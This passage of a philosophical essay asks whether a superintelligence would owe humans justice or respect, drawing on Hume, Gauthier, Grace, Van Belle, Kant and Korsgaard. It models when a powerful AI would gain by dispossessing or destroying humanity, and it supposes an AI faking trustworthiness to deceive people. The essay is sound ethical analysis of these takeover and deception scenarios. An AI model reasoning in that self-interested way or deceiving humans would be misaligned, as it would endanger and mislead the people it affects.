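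Trusteeship offers another kind of protection. A trustee could raise objections on behalf of someone who can't raise their own, and ask whether that person would have reason to reject a principle if they could understand it. This works well for a person who feels pain, enjoys company and has interests that others can recognize. But a trustee could do the same for a dog and, if ants feel anything, for a colony of ants. The line would then no longer separate humans from ants as threshold contractualism requires. Some people would welcome this, since it would oblige Hawking's builder to consider objections made on the ants' behalf. Human persons would still keep the protection they had, because giving ants a trustee takes no standing away from us.

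Scanlon considers trusteeship for animals, but for humans he suggests that the test covers any being of a kind that is normally capable of judgment-sensitive attitudes. He also suggests that we have good reason to include people with severe disabilities because they are born to us, or to others to whom we must justify ourselves. Critics will object that a being's kind and parentage are not facts about its own mind, and that relying on them comes close to favouring humans for being human.

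Replies of this sort also have to work for a nonhuman agent. Arneson considers Robert Nozick's suggestion that members of any species may favour their own kind. He replies that equality for all humans would require a duty to do so, not just permission, and imagines a Martian who would rather save ten ordinary humans than one demented Martian but thinks morality forbids it. Permission to favour one's own species would allow humans to protect people with severe disabilities, but it would give a superintelligence no reason to protect them. Scanlon's appeal to birth handles this case better, because it includes anyone born to those to whom an agent owes justification. A superintelligence that had to justify itself to human parents would have to consider their reasons for rejecting any principle that left their children unprotected. But that protection is indirect, and it is least secure for a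 disabled person who has outlived everyone who cared for them.

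## Agreements for mutual advantage and the exclusion of the weak

Mutual-advantage contractarianism is the view that duties of justice hold only between parties who each gain by accepting them. On this view, a being's claims depend on its strength relative to others, whereas Rawls gives equal standing to everyone above a minimum of moral capacity. If mutual-advantage contractarianism is correct, a powerful enough superintelligence would owe humans no duties of justice, and something close to the ant comparison would succeed as a moral argument.

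### Hume's powerless creatures

In "Of Justice", the third section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume argues that justice exists only because it is useful. If nature supplied everything anyone could want, nobody would bother to call anything "mine". After a shipwreck, nobody thinks it a crime to grab whatever might keep them alive, whoever owned it. Rules of justice are useful between these extremes, he says, where goods are limited and people favor themselves, but everyone can do better by following the rules.

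Hume then imagines a species living among humans that is rational, but so much weaker than us in body and mind that it could never resist us or make us feel its resentment. He concludes that we would not be bound by justice towards these creatures, and that they could own nothing we wanted. Society, he writes, "supposes a degree of equality", whereas we would command these creatures and they would obey.

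Hume's creatures can reason, but he still places them outside justice because they can't resist us. Their weakness of mind matters only because it contributes to that inability. On his reasoning, a brilliant species that couldn't harm us would also fall outside justice, while a duller one that could burn our cities might be worth making an agreement with. The passage therefore supports a similar premise about power rather than the gap premise itself, on which regard falls as cognitive distance grows.

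The premise about power, like the distance reading of the gap premise, makes a being's claims depend on who else is around. Humans would lose their claims of justice against a superintelligence once it could overpower them without loss to itself, even if they reasoned as well as ever. The same premise favours humans while they are the stronger party. An AI system that could reason but couldn't resist its owners would be in the position of Hume's creatures, and humans would owe it no justice until it became dangerous.

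Hume leaves the creatures some protection. The "laws of humanity" would require us to give them "gentle usage", and he thinks humans stand in this same relation to animals. The builder in Hawking's dam story would therefore do the ants no injustice, but if ants can suffer, it might still be wrong to drown them when he could easily have spared them.

Hume also writes that the superiority of Europeans over American Indians "tempted us to imagine ourselves" in the same position towards them, and that Europeans threw off humanity as well as justice. The word "imagine" suggests he thought they were mistaken. But if their only mistake was to overestimate their own strength, invaders whom nobody could resist would have made no mistake about justice. Many readers will take that as a reason to reject the theory.

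His other example is women, whom he says men in many nations have reduced to a similar slavery. He says men are strong enough to maintain this if they stay united, but women can usually win over enough of them to break the "confederacy". The remark is condescending, but it raises the possibility, missing from the dam story, that the strong may be divided. Several superintelligent systems with conflicting aims might each have a use for human allies, though they might also settle their differences in ways that harm us.

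Rawls adopted much of this account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, he followed Hume in describing "circumstances of justice", the conditions that make rules of justice possible and necessary. One of his conditions is that nobody is strong enough to dominate everyone else. This condition is in tension with his claim that the two moral powers are sufficient for equal justice, because a superintelligence might dominate humans who still have both powers.

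### Gauthier's bargain

David Gauthier developed the best-known modern version of the theory in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), which tries to show that even someone who cares nothing for other people has reason to be moral. Such a person can gain a lot from cooperation, but can often gain more by cheating while everyone else cooperates. If everybody reasons like this, they all cheat and all end up worse off. Gauthier's solution is to become a "constrained maximizer", someone who keeps agreements with others disposed to keep theirs, even when cheating would bring a larger gain. He argues that constrained maximizers benefit overall, because people cooperate only with those they trust.

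The parties must also settle how to divide the gains. Let *u*₀ be what a party gets without an agreement, *u*\* the most it could hope to get from one, and *u* what a proposed agreement gives it. Its relative concession is

(*u*\* − *u*) / (*u*\* − *u*₀).

Gauthier recommends the agreement that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible. Suppose a superintelligence could gain at most 100 from a joint project and a human at most 10, and neither gains anything without the other. Suppose also that for every tenth of its maximum that one party gives up, the other gains a tenth of its own maximum. Under Gauthier's rule, the superintelligence gets 50 and the human gets 5, because each concedes half and any other split would make one of them concede more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gauthier gave up this account of bargaining in 2013 and proposed instead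 to make the smallest proportionate gain as large as possible, which leads to the same split in this example.

Gauthier also restricts what the parties may bring to the negotiation. His "Lockean proviso", quoted in Lehning's *Right Constraints?* (1990), forbids you from worsening other people's situation unless this is necessary to avoid worsening your own. The baseline is how they would have fared in your absence, so failing to help them doesn't count as making them worse off. A superintelligence would violate the proviso if it seized the world's farmland to improve its position and then offered to sell us food.

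A weak party that takes part in the bargain therefore does fairly well. But it may have trouble getting included, because Gauthier's agents accept these limits only to cooperate, and they have no reason to cooperate with someone if they would gain more by robbing them.

Suppose humans hold a resource worth 10 to a superintelligence. Under an agreement that leaves humans safe, the superintelligence would give up 3 and end up with 7. If humans can resist enough to make it lose 6 in seizing the resource, it would end up with only 4, so it agrees. If it becomes so powerful that it would lose only 1, it would end up with 9, so it takes the resource.

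More generally, let *t* be what the terms of an agreement cost the stronger party and *f* what it would cost to use force. The agreement is better for it when 10 − *t* > 10 − *f*, which simplifies to

*t* < *f*.

The value of the resource cancels out, and the needs and intelligence of humans affect the result only through *t* or *f*. When *f* is 1, humans could still get an agreement by asking for less, such as terms that leave the superintelligence 0.5 worse off. But the most they can ask for shrinks as *f* falls, and when *f* reaches zero they are in the position of Hume's creatures.

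Humans might try to make the agreement early, while *f* is still 6, and hope that it lasts after *f* falls to 1. An agent that simply maximizes would then break it, since 9 is more than 7. A constrained maximizer would keep it, but critics doubt that this is rational. The fact that an agent benefited from acquiring a disposition doesn't show that it is rational to act on it after receiving the benefit.

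Gauthier also assumes that people can tell, more often than not, who is trustworthy. A superintelligence might fake trustworthiness well enough to fool humans, and it would then gain nothing by being sincere. Intelligence therefore does matter here, because others have less reason to keep their word to a being that is easy to deceive.

### What ants could sell

Force has another cost. Anyone who destroys or drives off the weaker party loses whatever that party would have gone on supplying. If *b* is the value of those future supplies, an agreement is better when

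*t* < *f* + *b*.

If *f* is 1 and *b* is 4, seizing the resource leaves the superintelligence with 5, so it prefers an agreement that leaves it with 7. Humans who can't fight might therefore still be safe if they are useful. People who doubt that we would be useful often reply that "we don't trade with ants".

Katja Grace (2023) used this reply as the title of a post for AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI. She thinks people who say it picture trade as a swap of fixed objects, which a strong enough party can steal instead. But much of what ants could offer is labour, which we can't get by force. Force only lets us kill the ants and take back the little food they have taken from us.

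She lists many services ants could provide. They could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of skyscrapers, carry glue to a crack in a wall, dig a tunnel for a garden pipe, or check a house's foundations for rot. They could sniff out drugs and explosives. Farmers have used them against pests since about the year 400. They could also leave our kitchens, so that we wouldn't need to poison them.

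Grace estimates what this labour would cost. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants need 2 kilograms of food, which costs around $3 if the food is sugar. She raises this to $5 because the ants would need more than they eat to give up foraging. To estimate how much they could carry, she uses a colony of meat ants that takes weeks to strip a carcass. If it clears a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot in three weeks, it moves about 70 grams a day, and she guesses that a small cafeteria drops less than 50 grams of crumbs. Ants could therefore sweep the floor for about $5 a day, while human cleaners charge around $35 an hour. The estimate is very rough and mixes figures for different colonies, but sweeping a floor is one of the jobs at which ants have the least advantage over us.

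Grace concludes that the obstacle to this trade is communication. Nobody can explain to ants which jobs need doing or that they would get sugar in return, and an ant may not have the memory to keep a promise it made five minutes ago. Humans and an AI that can talk to us would not have these problems. For the comparison to fit, we would have to be better than the AI at many valuable tasks, and it would have to be eager to hire us but unable to tell us so.

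One objection is that ants with a language still wouldn't understand most of what we wanted. A talking ant might not grasp what a submarine is, let alone report whether a navy is building one. Grace expects this objection and answers that useful deals need few concepts. "Go over there and we won't kill you" would be worth a lot to both sides. But this example shows how bad a deal's terms can be. A superintelligence could make humans the same offer about the whole of Australia, and we would have good reason to accept.

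Trained animals are a more serious problem for Grace's explanation. Dogs, horses and oxen understand many of our signals, and people have long fed and housed them in return for work. Yet their owners decide what they get, and farmers who bought tractors generally stopped keeping teams of horses. Being able to communicate with people didn't get the horses much of a share in what they produced, or protect them once there was a cheaper alternative.

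Someone who sides with Grace could answer that a horse understands commands but can't negotiate, whereas humans can propose terms, remember broken promises, and organize strikes. These abilities might get humans better terms than horses got, but only while human work is worth having, because a strike achieves nothing when nobody needs the workers.

Grace accepts much of this. Ants can do many things we can't, while AI systems may eventually do everything humans do, and she suggests that such a system might want to trade with ants for longer than with us. But she points out that AI could become very powerful some time before it could do every human job, so humans might keep "a bunch of niche uses" in the meantime. Even an unskilled creature can add value by moving out of the way when asked.

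### Whether comparative advantage protects humans

Economists have a well-known reason to think that someone who is worse at everything can still be worth trading with. Suppose that in an hour a machine can produce 1,000 designs or do 100 repairs, while a human can produce 1 design or do 10 repairs. The machine is better at both, but ten repairs would take it six minutes, in which it could produce 100 designs. If it gives the human 10 designs for doing the repairs instead, it comes out 90 designs ahead, and the human gets 10 designs for an hour's work rather than 1. The human has a *comparative advantage* in repairs because the human gives up fewer designs for each repair than the machine does.

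The arithmetic is correct, but it compares trading only with leaving each other alone, and a much stronger party has other options. It therefore does not support the conclusion some people draw, that humans will keep jobs and incomes however capable AI becomes. If the land and electricity that support the human could run a second machine, that machine would produce 1,000 designs an hour, far more than the 90 gained by trading. Unless getting rid of the human takes a great many resources, the first machine does better by doing so.

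Trade might not keep humans alive even if nobody attacked them. The gain in the example depends on the machine's time being scarce, and cheap copies would make it less scarce. The price of a repair would then fall towards the cost of running another copy. Machines could also outbid humans for farmland to use for solar panels, which would push up the price of food. If an hour's work buys 10 designs and enough food to live on costs 12 designs, the human would starve despite being better off trading than not trading.

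However, the powerful can sometimes use fewer resources by making a deal with the weak than by destroying them. Mosquitoes are a good test, since hardly anyone would mourn them. If we could offer them stored animal blood in return for never biting humans again, the deal might well take fewer resources than exterminating them, and we would then have reason to accept it even if we gave their interests no weight. Better technology could reduce the resources needed for extermination, but it could also reduce those needed to supply the blood. Anyone who predicts that a superintelligence would destroy us has to explain why the resources needed to destroy us would fall faster than those needed to live with us.

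The difference in timing is part of an explanation. Destroying humanity uses resources once, while peaceful terms use them every year. Suppose the terms use 3 more units of resources a year than human work brings in, and destroying humanity uses 30 units. Any agent that looks more than ten years ahead would then lose less by destroying humanity. If human work brings in more than the terms use, the agent never gains from destruction on these figures. The dispute therefore depends on whether human work would be worth more to a superintelligence than the resources we use.

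Trade and dispossession can also happen together. European colonists traded with Native Americans on a large scale, mainly for furs and deerskins, and bought some of their land. They also took a great deal of land by force. Traders needed Native Americans' skills and labour, which they couldn't easily seize, but this need didn't protect the land from other colonists.

### A chain of successors

A superintelligence might not always be the strongest party. In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Jean-Paul Van Belle proposes a principle of "recurprocity", a blend of recursion and reciprocity. A superintelligence that expects something superior to replace it may hope to be treated roughly as it treats its own inferiors, which gives it a reason to treat humans well. Van Belle considers this a special case of the Golden Rule and adds that the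 superintelligence should also consider its successor's successors.

The proposal offers something to humans who can neither fight nor work, because it relies on the superintelligence's own future weakness. Van Belle gives the principle a "high" confidence rating, but he describes his ratings as subjective and tentative and says that no empirical evidence supports his list of principles. He gives the same rating to a principle on which a superintelligence would put its own needs above ours. The two principles are compatible if kindness to humans takes few resources, but they conflict if it takes many.

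To be rational, the hope has to pass a fairly strict test. Let *B* be what the superintelligence gains if its successor treats it well. Let *q*₁ be the probability of good treatment if it has been kind to humans, and *q*₀ the probability if it hasn't. If kindness costs *t*, it is worth the cost when

(*q*₁ − *q*₀) × *B* > *t*.

With *B* at 100 and *t* at 3, kindness needs to raise the probability by only slightly more than three percentage points. But if the successor would be kind anyway, or ruthless anyway, the superintelligence gains nothing by being kind to humans.

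The successor would therefore need some reason to care what happened to us. It might reward kindness to impress its own successor, which would do the same. This could work if every system expects another to follow. But a system that knows it is the last has nobody to impress. The system before it can foresee this and so expects no reward for kindness. The same reasoning applies to each earlier system, back to the first superintelligence. Uncertainty about which system will be last could preserve the incentive to be kind.

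Even then, kindness is only one of the stable patterns. If each system expects its successor to ignore the past and take what it wants, none of them gains by being kind. A superintelligence would therefore need evidence that later systems will follow the kinder pattern. It might also avoid the problem by building no successor, or by building one that is loyal to it, and then its treatment of humans would not affect how it is treated later.

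The hope could also rest on similarity. If the successor will reason much as the superintelligence does, the superintelligence's choice to spare humans is evidence that the successor will make a similar choice, even if the successor never learns what happened to us. Decision theorists disagree about whether such evidence is a reason to act when the act doesn't cause the result. The argument is also weaker if the successor is very different from the system it replaces, as something far superior may well be.

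The principle is awkward for humans because we are also part of the chain. If each system treats its predecessor as that predecessor treated those below it, a superintelligence would treat us as we have treated farmed animals, and perhaps anthills. We would fare better if it ignored our record, but if every system ignored the past, the chain would give none of them a reason to be kind.

### Prudence and justice

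Every reason given so far for a superintelligence to spare humans refers to its own advantage. Suppose it breaks an agreement with us and later regrets this because other systems no longer trust it. Mutual-advantage contractarianism can explain why this was a mistake, but only in the sense that a bad investment is a mistake. The philosopher Nicholas Southwood objects that the theory gives a wrongdoer no reason for guilt, only for annoyance at having acted irrationally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this along with a second objection, that the theory can't explain why we owe certain duties to all human beings whatever their abilities, because treating truly powerless people as equals brings the powerful no advantage.

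Contractarians reply that their theory excludes fewer beings than people think. Eggers points out that the agreement in Gauthier's theory is hypothetical, so it doesn't exclude a small child or someone in a coma merely because they can't expressly consent. Lawrence Becker argues that many disabled people already contribute or could do so with suitable support, and that everyone would benefit from a form of social insurance that covers the rest. The insurance argument works best among people who could become disabled themselves. A superintelligence would not need to insure itself against becoming human, though it might want insurance against being damaged or surpassed.

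Andrew Cohen proposes a way to protect beings that have nothing to offer. In his example, Bob refuses to make any agreement with Jane unless she recognizes that his dog Rosko has moral standing. If she agrees and then harms Rosko, she wrongs the dog as well as Bob. Humans could gain standing in the same way if one powerful system cared about us and made our safety a condition of its agreements with other such systems. But Julia Tanner objects that such standing depends on what the powerful happen to care about. It may cover dogs and leave out ants, and those who grant it may make exceptions whenever it conflicts with their other interests.

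A bolder contractarian would accept that the theory describes prudence and deny that this is a fault. Gauthier was addressing people who ask why they should be moral at all. If an agent doesn't care about us, calling it unjust gives it no reason it would recognize to treat us better. Gauthier also expected people who live by fair agreements to develop real concern for one another. That may be true of humans, who tend to grow fond of those they work with, but the bargaining argument doesn't imply that a machine would.

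This reply makes the theory more useful for predicting what a self-interested superintelligence would do, but weaker as an account of what it would owe us. The theory's implication that the powerful owe the powerless nothing then means only that the powerful have nothing to gain by restraint. Someone who thinks Europeans wronged the people they conquered, no matter how little those people could do about it, already believes in duties that don't depend on power. Hume believed in them too. He thought we owed gentle treatment to creatures who could never demand it, but he called this humanity and kept the word "justice" for dealings between rough equals.

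## Kantian respect for rational agency

Hume thought that the strong could owe the weak kindness but not justice. Immanuel Kant argued in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that people have strict duties to one another regardless of who is stronger. He based these duties on *rational agency*, the capacity to set ends and to act on reasons one can reflect on. A superintelligence with this capacity would owe humans the same duties, however much better it reasoned.

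### The argument of the *Groundwork*

Most practical rules apply only to people who want a certain result. Kant remarks that a doctor's rules for curing a patient and a poisoner's rules for killing one are equally good as rules of skill. For Kant, a moral law would have to apply whatever a person wanted, and he calls such a rule a categorical imperative. He argues that it couldn't depend on the peculiarities of human psychology, so if it holds at all, it holds for every rational being.

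Kant then looks for something that could ground a law of this kind. The things people want have only conditional worth. Food, for example, would be worth nothing if nobody needed to eat. If all worth were conditional, no practical principle would hold for everyone. So something must have worth of its own, as an "end in itself", and Kant says that this is rational nature.

1. Each human being necessarily thinks of his own existence as an end in itself.
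2. Every other rational being thinks of its own existence in the same way, and on the same rational ground.
3. So rational nature is an end in itself for everyone, and not just from each being's own point of view.

Kant says in a footnote that the claim about other rational beings is only a postulate at this stage, and that he will support it in the book's last section.

The resulting principle, the Formula of Humanity, requires people to treat humanity, in themselves and others, "always at the same time as end and never merely as means". Allen Wood, who translated the text, notes that "humanity" here means rational nature, not the human species. In one of Kant's examples, a man borrows money on a promise he knows he won't keep. The lender can't share the purpose of this transaction, so the borrower is using him merely as a means. In *Fellow Creatures*, a lecture on Kant and animals, Korsgaard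 (2004) explains that victims of force or deception have no chance to consent. A passenger also uses a taxi driver as a means, but not merely as a means, because the driver can agree to it.

Another version of Kant's categorical imperative asks whether everyone could act on the same principle. This test works well for the false promise, because nobody could get a loan by promising to repay it if everyone made such promises falsely. Korsgaard points out that it works badly for violence, since killing someone is equally effective however many people do it. The Formula of Humanity is therefore more useful for judging what a superintelligence could do to humans.

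Kant's formula of humanity would forbid Hawking's dam if people lived in the valley. The builder wouldn't be using them, since he would be just as happy if the valley were empty, but the formula also requires him to treat them as ends. Kant says that persons limit what others may choose to do, and he counts attacks on their freedom and property as violations of the formula. Kantians do have difficulty with projects that only risk harming someone, because nearly every project does, but the builder knows that these residents will drown.

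The formula also condemns a milder indifference than the builder's. Kant imagines a prosperous man who takes nothing from other people but sees no reason to help them. His first objection is that this man can't want everyone to be like him, because he may need help one day. A superintelligence that would never need help might escape this objection. Kant's second objection is that if people are ends in themselves, others must adopt those people's ends as their own as far as they can. This applies even to an agent with no needs, so a superintelligence that gave human interests no weight would be doing wrong even if it left us alone.

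### Price and dignity

Kant says everything of worth has either a price or a dignity. Something has a price if something else can replace it as an equivalent. Skill and hard work have a market price, while wit and a lively imagination have what he calls an affective price, because people enjoy them. Something with dignity has no equivalent. His examples are keeping promises and being benevolent on principle, and he also attributes dignity to humanity insofar as it is capable of morality.

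Kant distinguishes what has a price from what has dignity, and most of what would make a superintelligence superior to humans has a price. Its engineering might be worth more than all human engineering put together, and it would be reasonable to give it a human engineer's job. But Kant says that dignity is so far above price that the two can't be compared, so the value of the machine's work, however great, wouldn't entitle the machine to use the engineer as it liked.

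Someone could reply that dignity comes in degrees, and that a superintelligence has more of it than a person even though both are beyond price. Kant doesn't discuss this reply directly, but his definition suggests that greater dignity couldn't entitle a superintelligence to sacrifice a person. If it did, something could take the person's place, and the person would have a price after all. A ranking of dignity that permitted no such sacrifice would be consistent with Kant's definition, but it would give the superintelligence no right to use anyone.

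Bader, in *The dignity of humanity*, offers another explanation. He argues that dignity is a status and not a kind of value. When an agent asks whether everyone could act on its principle, the question covers a certain set of beings, and to have dignity is to belong to that set because of one's humanity. Let *D* be the set. A principle is acceptable only if it could hold as a law for

every *x* in *D*.

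This condition doesn't measure how well *x* reasons. A being either belongs to *D* or doesn't, so reasoning ability above the minimum makes no difference, as with Rawls's range property.

The dam case shows how treating dignity as a status differs from weighing interests. In the earlier formula, the builder spares the ants only when *w* × *L* > *p*, so he sacrifices them if the price *p* is large enough. Giving humans a much larger *w* would only raise the *p* at which someone could sacrifice them. Giving every human an infinite *w* would mean that no *p* was large enough, but then one death and ten deaths would be equally bad. If dignity is a status, whether the builder may drown people for his dam doesn't depend on *w*. A drawback is that the status doesn't tell a rescuer what to do when there is medicine for only one of two people. It does imply that a superintelligence couldn't claim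 the medicine simply for being superior.

### From valuing one's own agency to valuing everyone's

Kant's claim about other rational beings needs more support than a footnote gives it, and Korsgaard has tried to provide more. She argues backwards from an ordinary choice, such as a woman's decision to spend her evenings learning the cello.

1. She is aware of her wish to play, so she can ask whether it gives her a good reason to practise.
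2. According to Korsgaard, playing the cello has no value that is independent of people's interest in it.
3. The woman nevertheless thinks that practising is worthwhile, so she takes her own interest in it to be enough to make it so.
4. In doing this she treats herself as a source of value. Her playing matters because she matters.
5. She can do this because she is a rational agent, and so are other people. So she must treat them as sources of value too.

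Philosophers call this a regress argument because it traces the value of an end back to the condition that gives it value. Sebo (2019), reviewing Korsgaard's later book on animals, summarizes her theory as showing that anyone who values anything must value all rational beings as ends. If the argument works, it is a powerful one to use against a superintelligence, because it assumes only that the machine thinks something is worth doing, such as building a dam, and not that it cares about anyone.

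Critics have attacked several parts of the argument. Someone who loves an old forest may say she cares about it because it is valuable whether or not anyone takes an interest in it. She wouldn't have to treat herself as the source of its value. Rae Langton objects that something can give value to other things without having value itself. A signature, for instance, can make a cheque worth a thousand pounds, although the ink is worth almost nothing.

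The most disputed step is from "my agency matters to me" to "yours matters to me". An egoist can accept everything before it and say that her concerns matter to her just because they are hers. Korsgaard answers that this reason couldn't be generalized, so it would leave us with no duties to other people. That is a good answer to someone who accepts duties to people but denies duties to animals, but a consistent egoist would accept that she has no duties to either. Korsgaard also finds it odd to expect others to respect my concerns just because they are mine. Humans constantly need this respect from each other, so few of us can ignore this point. A superintelligence that could get what it wanted without asking might never have to make a claim on anyone.

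She also asks the egoist what "me" includes. If it means only me at this moment, I have no reason to think that anyone's concerns will matter tomorrow. If it includes whoever occupies my body tomorrow, I am already generalizing, and I have to explain why I stop there. This question would be even harder for an AI system than for a human, since the system might run as thousands of copies and be updated often. But it could answer that "me" includes every system with the same goals. That would cover its copies and successors but leave out humans, so Korsgaard would still have to show that the machine must value its agency and not just its goals.

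In an earlier book, *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard argues that reasons are public in the way that word meanings are. She says that if somebody calls my name, I can't hear it as mere noise, and if somebody asks how I would like to be treated as I am treating him, I can't help feeling the force of the question. Critics reply that understanding another person's reason is different from sharing it. A chess player understands why her opponent wants to keep his queen, but this doesn't give her a reason to protect it.

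These objections make it doubtful that an agent who values only its own agency is inconsistent, but they don't show that such an agent may treat others as it pleases. People can accept the Formula of Humanity for other reasons, such as that it explains what is wrong with slavery, which Korsgaard expects nearly any modern person to list as an obvious wrong. A slave owner who values only his own freedom still wrongs his slaves, even if nobody can find a contradiction in his thinking.

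### Rationality and intelligence

According to Korsgaard, people often confuse rationality with intelligence. She uses "intelligence" for the ability to learn from experience, as when a puppy that has met a porcupine and a beehive learns to avoid both. A rational animal is also aware of why it is inclined to do something, so it can ask whether it should. Someone who has been stung can notice that she now avoids anything striped and ask whether that makes sense. Korsgaard suspects that humans seem so much more intelligent than other animals partly because they combine the two abilities.

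On Korsgaard's account, as on Rawls's, the gap between ants and humans may differ in kind from the gap between humans and a superintelligence. As far as we know, ants can't ask whether their inclinations are good reasons, while humans can. A superintelligence might ask this more often and answer it better, but it would be doing something humans can also do. Kant also thinks that moral concepts originate in the most ordinary human reason as much as in the most theoretical. If so, a superintelligence could be far better than humans at predicting the results of an action without having any special access to the moral law.

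A machine could also be extremely intelligent without being rational in this sense. If it learned superbly but never assessed its own aims, it would resemble a very clever animal. It would have no duties, and it could no more wrong us by destroying our homes than a storm could. (Whether a machine could assess its aims and still not care about us is a separate problem.)

Rationality in Korsgaard's sense still seems to come in degrees, since some people reflect often and others hardly ever. A superintelligence might also conclude that much of what humans call reflection is just making excuses for what they were going to do anyway. A Kantian can answer that the duty is owed to anyone who can ask what to do, however badly they answer. A person who makes excuses is at least trying to have a reason, which suggests she accepts that she needs one.

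That answer doesn't cover people who can't raise the question. Korsgaard thinks infants, people with dementia and people with severe cognitive disabilities are still rational beings, even if their reason is undeveloped or not working. She says childhood is a stage in a person's life, not a type of being. She doesn't defend this view in the lecture, and it is harder to accept for people whose reason will never develop, a case that was also difficult for Rawls.

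### What "humanity" refers to

Kantians also disagree about which capacity deserves respect. In his notes to the *Groundwork*, Wood describes humanity as the capacity to set ends, choose means to them and organize them into a whole that Kant calls happiness. Korsgaard has also defended this reading, on which the power to set ends is enough to deserve respect. It fits Kant's remark that rational nature differs from everything else in setting itself an end. But Kant also says that humanity has dignity insofar as it is capable of morality, which suggests that choosing ends cleverly may not be enough.

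Richard Dean argues for a more demanding reading in *The Value of Humanity in Kant's Moral Theory* (2006). He thinks the humanity we must treat as an end is a good will, meaning the will of someone committed to acting morally. The *Groundwork* opens by claiming that only a good will is good without limitation, so on this reading it would be strange for Kant to give absolute worth to a capacity that thoroughly bad people share.

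The table shows whom each reading would cover.

| What deserves respect | A person committed to morality | A ruthless but capable person | A machine that plans brilliantly but has no capacity for morality |
|---|---|---|---|
| The power to set ends | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| The capacity for morality | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| A good will | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

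On all of these readings, a superintelligence gets no extra standing from reasoning better, but humans are more secure on some than on others. They are safest if setting ends is enough, because a superintelligence could hardly deny that we make plans, however poor it thought them. *Kant's Menschheit and Its Interpretations* objects that this conception has trouble with people who lack the power to set ends, people in traditional societies and people who prefer spontaneity to planning. The last two groups seem less of a problem, since someone who follows a custom or acts on a whim can still usually decide not to. This reading might also protect machines that feel nothing. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) consider it a realistic possibility that a strong enough form of agency is sufficient for a being to matter morally for its own sake.

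Humans would have a less secure claim to respect if only a good will deserved it. Kant thinks we can never be certain from experience that anyone has acted purely from duty, because self-love may be an unnoticed motive. He adds that a "cold-blooded observer" with enough experience of people may come to doubt whether there is any true virtue in the world. A superintelligence that was good at detecting motives might be such an observer. A defender of the good-will reading can reply that a good will requires a sincere commitment to morality, not a perfect record. The defender can also say that people ought to give each other the benefit of the doubt, but this may not help us with a superintelligence that has little doubt about our motives.

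Even then, the machine couldn't justify using us by pointing to its intelligence, because an intelligent being can have a bad will. It would have to show that its will was good. If it searched for people's moral failings to justify using those people for its projects, that would be fairly strong evidence that its will was not good.

### Kant on beings above us

Kant wrote about superior minds long before he wrote about dignity. In *Universal Natural History and Theory of the Heavens* (1755), he speculates that most planets have inhabitants, and that their minds improve with distance from the Sun because bodies farther out are made of lighter, finer matter, which hinders thought less. Mercury and Venus have the dullest inhabitants, humans are in the middle, and Jupiter and Saturn have the most perfect, who would see Isaac Newton as we see an ape. Jupiter's day lasts only ten hours, but Kant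 thinks its inhabitants would get as much done in five hours of daylight as humans do in twelve.

The book even compares humans to insects. Kant retells a satire in which the lice on a beggar's head take it for the whole world, until one of them notices a nobleman's head and announces that there are lice there too. He says the louse represents the condition of most people very well. But he is mocking the belief that nature exists for our benefit, and he doesn't infer that a higher being may treat us like lice.

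Kant doesn't say what the inhabitants of Saturn would owe us either. His silence isn't good evidence that he already believed in equal standing, since he published the *Groundwork* thirty years later. One passage suggests a moral ranking. Kant wonders whether the inhabitants of the outer planets are too wise to sin, and whether those nearest the Sun are so bound to physical matter that they aren't responsible for what they do. Beings that couldn't be responsible might have no dignity by his later standard. Humans would keep theirs, because he places them among the beings that can resist temptation but often don't.

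The later texts are much clearer. In the *Groundwork* Kant describes a *holy will*, which always wills what is good and so never feels the moral law as a command. "Ought" doesn't apply to it, so strictly speaking it has no duties to humans. But Kant says that it stands under the same objective laws as everyone else. A holy being would never want to treat people merely as means, so we are safer because it is superior to us in the respect that Kant cares about most.

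He also imagines all rational beings as belonging to a "realm of ends", a community under laws that each of them could have made. Ordinary members make these laws and are subject to them. The community may also have a sovereign, who makes laws without being subject to anyone else's will. Kant reserves this position for a being with no needs and no limits on its power. Any machine needs energy and can break down, so a superintelligence would be an ordinary member at most, and Kant says that duty applies to all members "in equal measure".

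For Kant, even the sovereign couldn't lower our standing. He writes that the essence of things doesn't change with their external relations, and that a human being must be judged, "even by the highest being", according to what gives that person absolute worth. This contradicts the distance reading of the gap premise, on which our standing depends on how far we fall below the judge. Kant does expect the sovereign to judge people's worth by how selflessly they behave, so some people may deserve more praise than others, but not for being clever. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) he adds that nobody, not even God, may use a human being merely as a means.

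Kant comes closest to the ant comparison in a short 1786 essay on the beginnings of human history. In a passage Korsgaard quotes, he says that man reached "a position of equality with all rational beings" by claiming to be an end in himself. Kant adds that this equality extends to higher beings. Even if they surpassed humans beyond all comparison in natural gifts, this wouldn't give them a right to treat humans as they pleased.

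### What the same line does to animals

In the same passage, Kant describes how man came to claim this equality. Man told the sheep that nature had given it its pelt for his use, not its own, and took the pelt to wear. From then on he saw animals as tools and no longer as fellow creatures. Kant therefore treats humans as equal to any higher being, and excludes animals from that equality by the same standard. He would probably have agreed with Hawking that it was "too bad for the ants", but denied that a superintelligence could ever say the same about us.

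Kant holds that we have no duties to animals because they can't make moral laws, not because their lives are worth little. As Korsgaard explains, he thinks a duty to someone is a constraint that comes from that person's will, and only a being that can make moral laws can constrain others in this way. Levine, in *Korsgaard on animals and ethics*, quotes Kant's example of a man who shoots his dog when it is too old to work. The man "does not fail in his duty to the dog", but he damages the kindness that he owes to other people. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Fellow Creatures* quotes Kant's name for our duties regarding animals, "merely indirect duties towards humanity".

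Kant's indirect duties regarding animals are fairly strict. He thought people should kill animals only quickly and painlessly, and never for sport. He condemned painful experiments done out of mere curiosity when there was another way to get the result. He also thought people shouldn't work animals beyond their strength, and should treat an old horse or dog like a member of the household. He praised the philosopher Leibniz to his students for once putting a worm back on its leaf after studying it.

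The duties Kant recognizes regarding animals depend on the psychological claim that cruelty to animals weakens the sympathy people need in dealing with each other. Few people feel much sympathy for ants, so flooding an anthill may do the builder's character little harm, and Kant would have little reason to object. Humans would be in a worse position if they depended on a duty of this kind, because a machine without sympathy would have none to lose by mistreating them. But Kant's theory gives humans a direct claim to respect, which doesn't depend on the machine's feelings.

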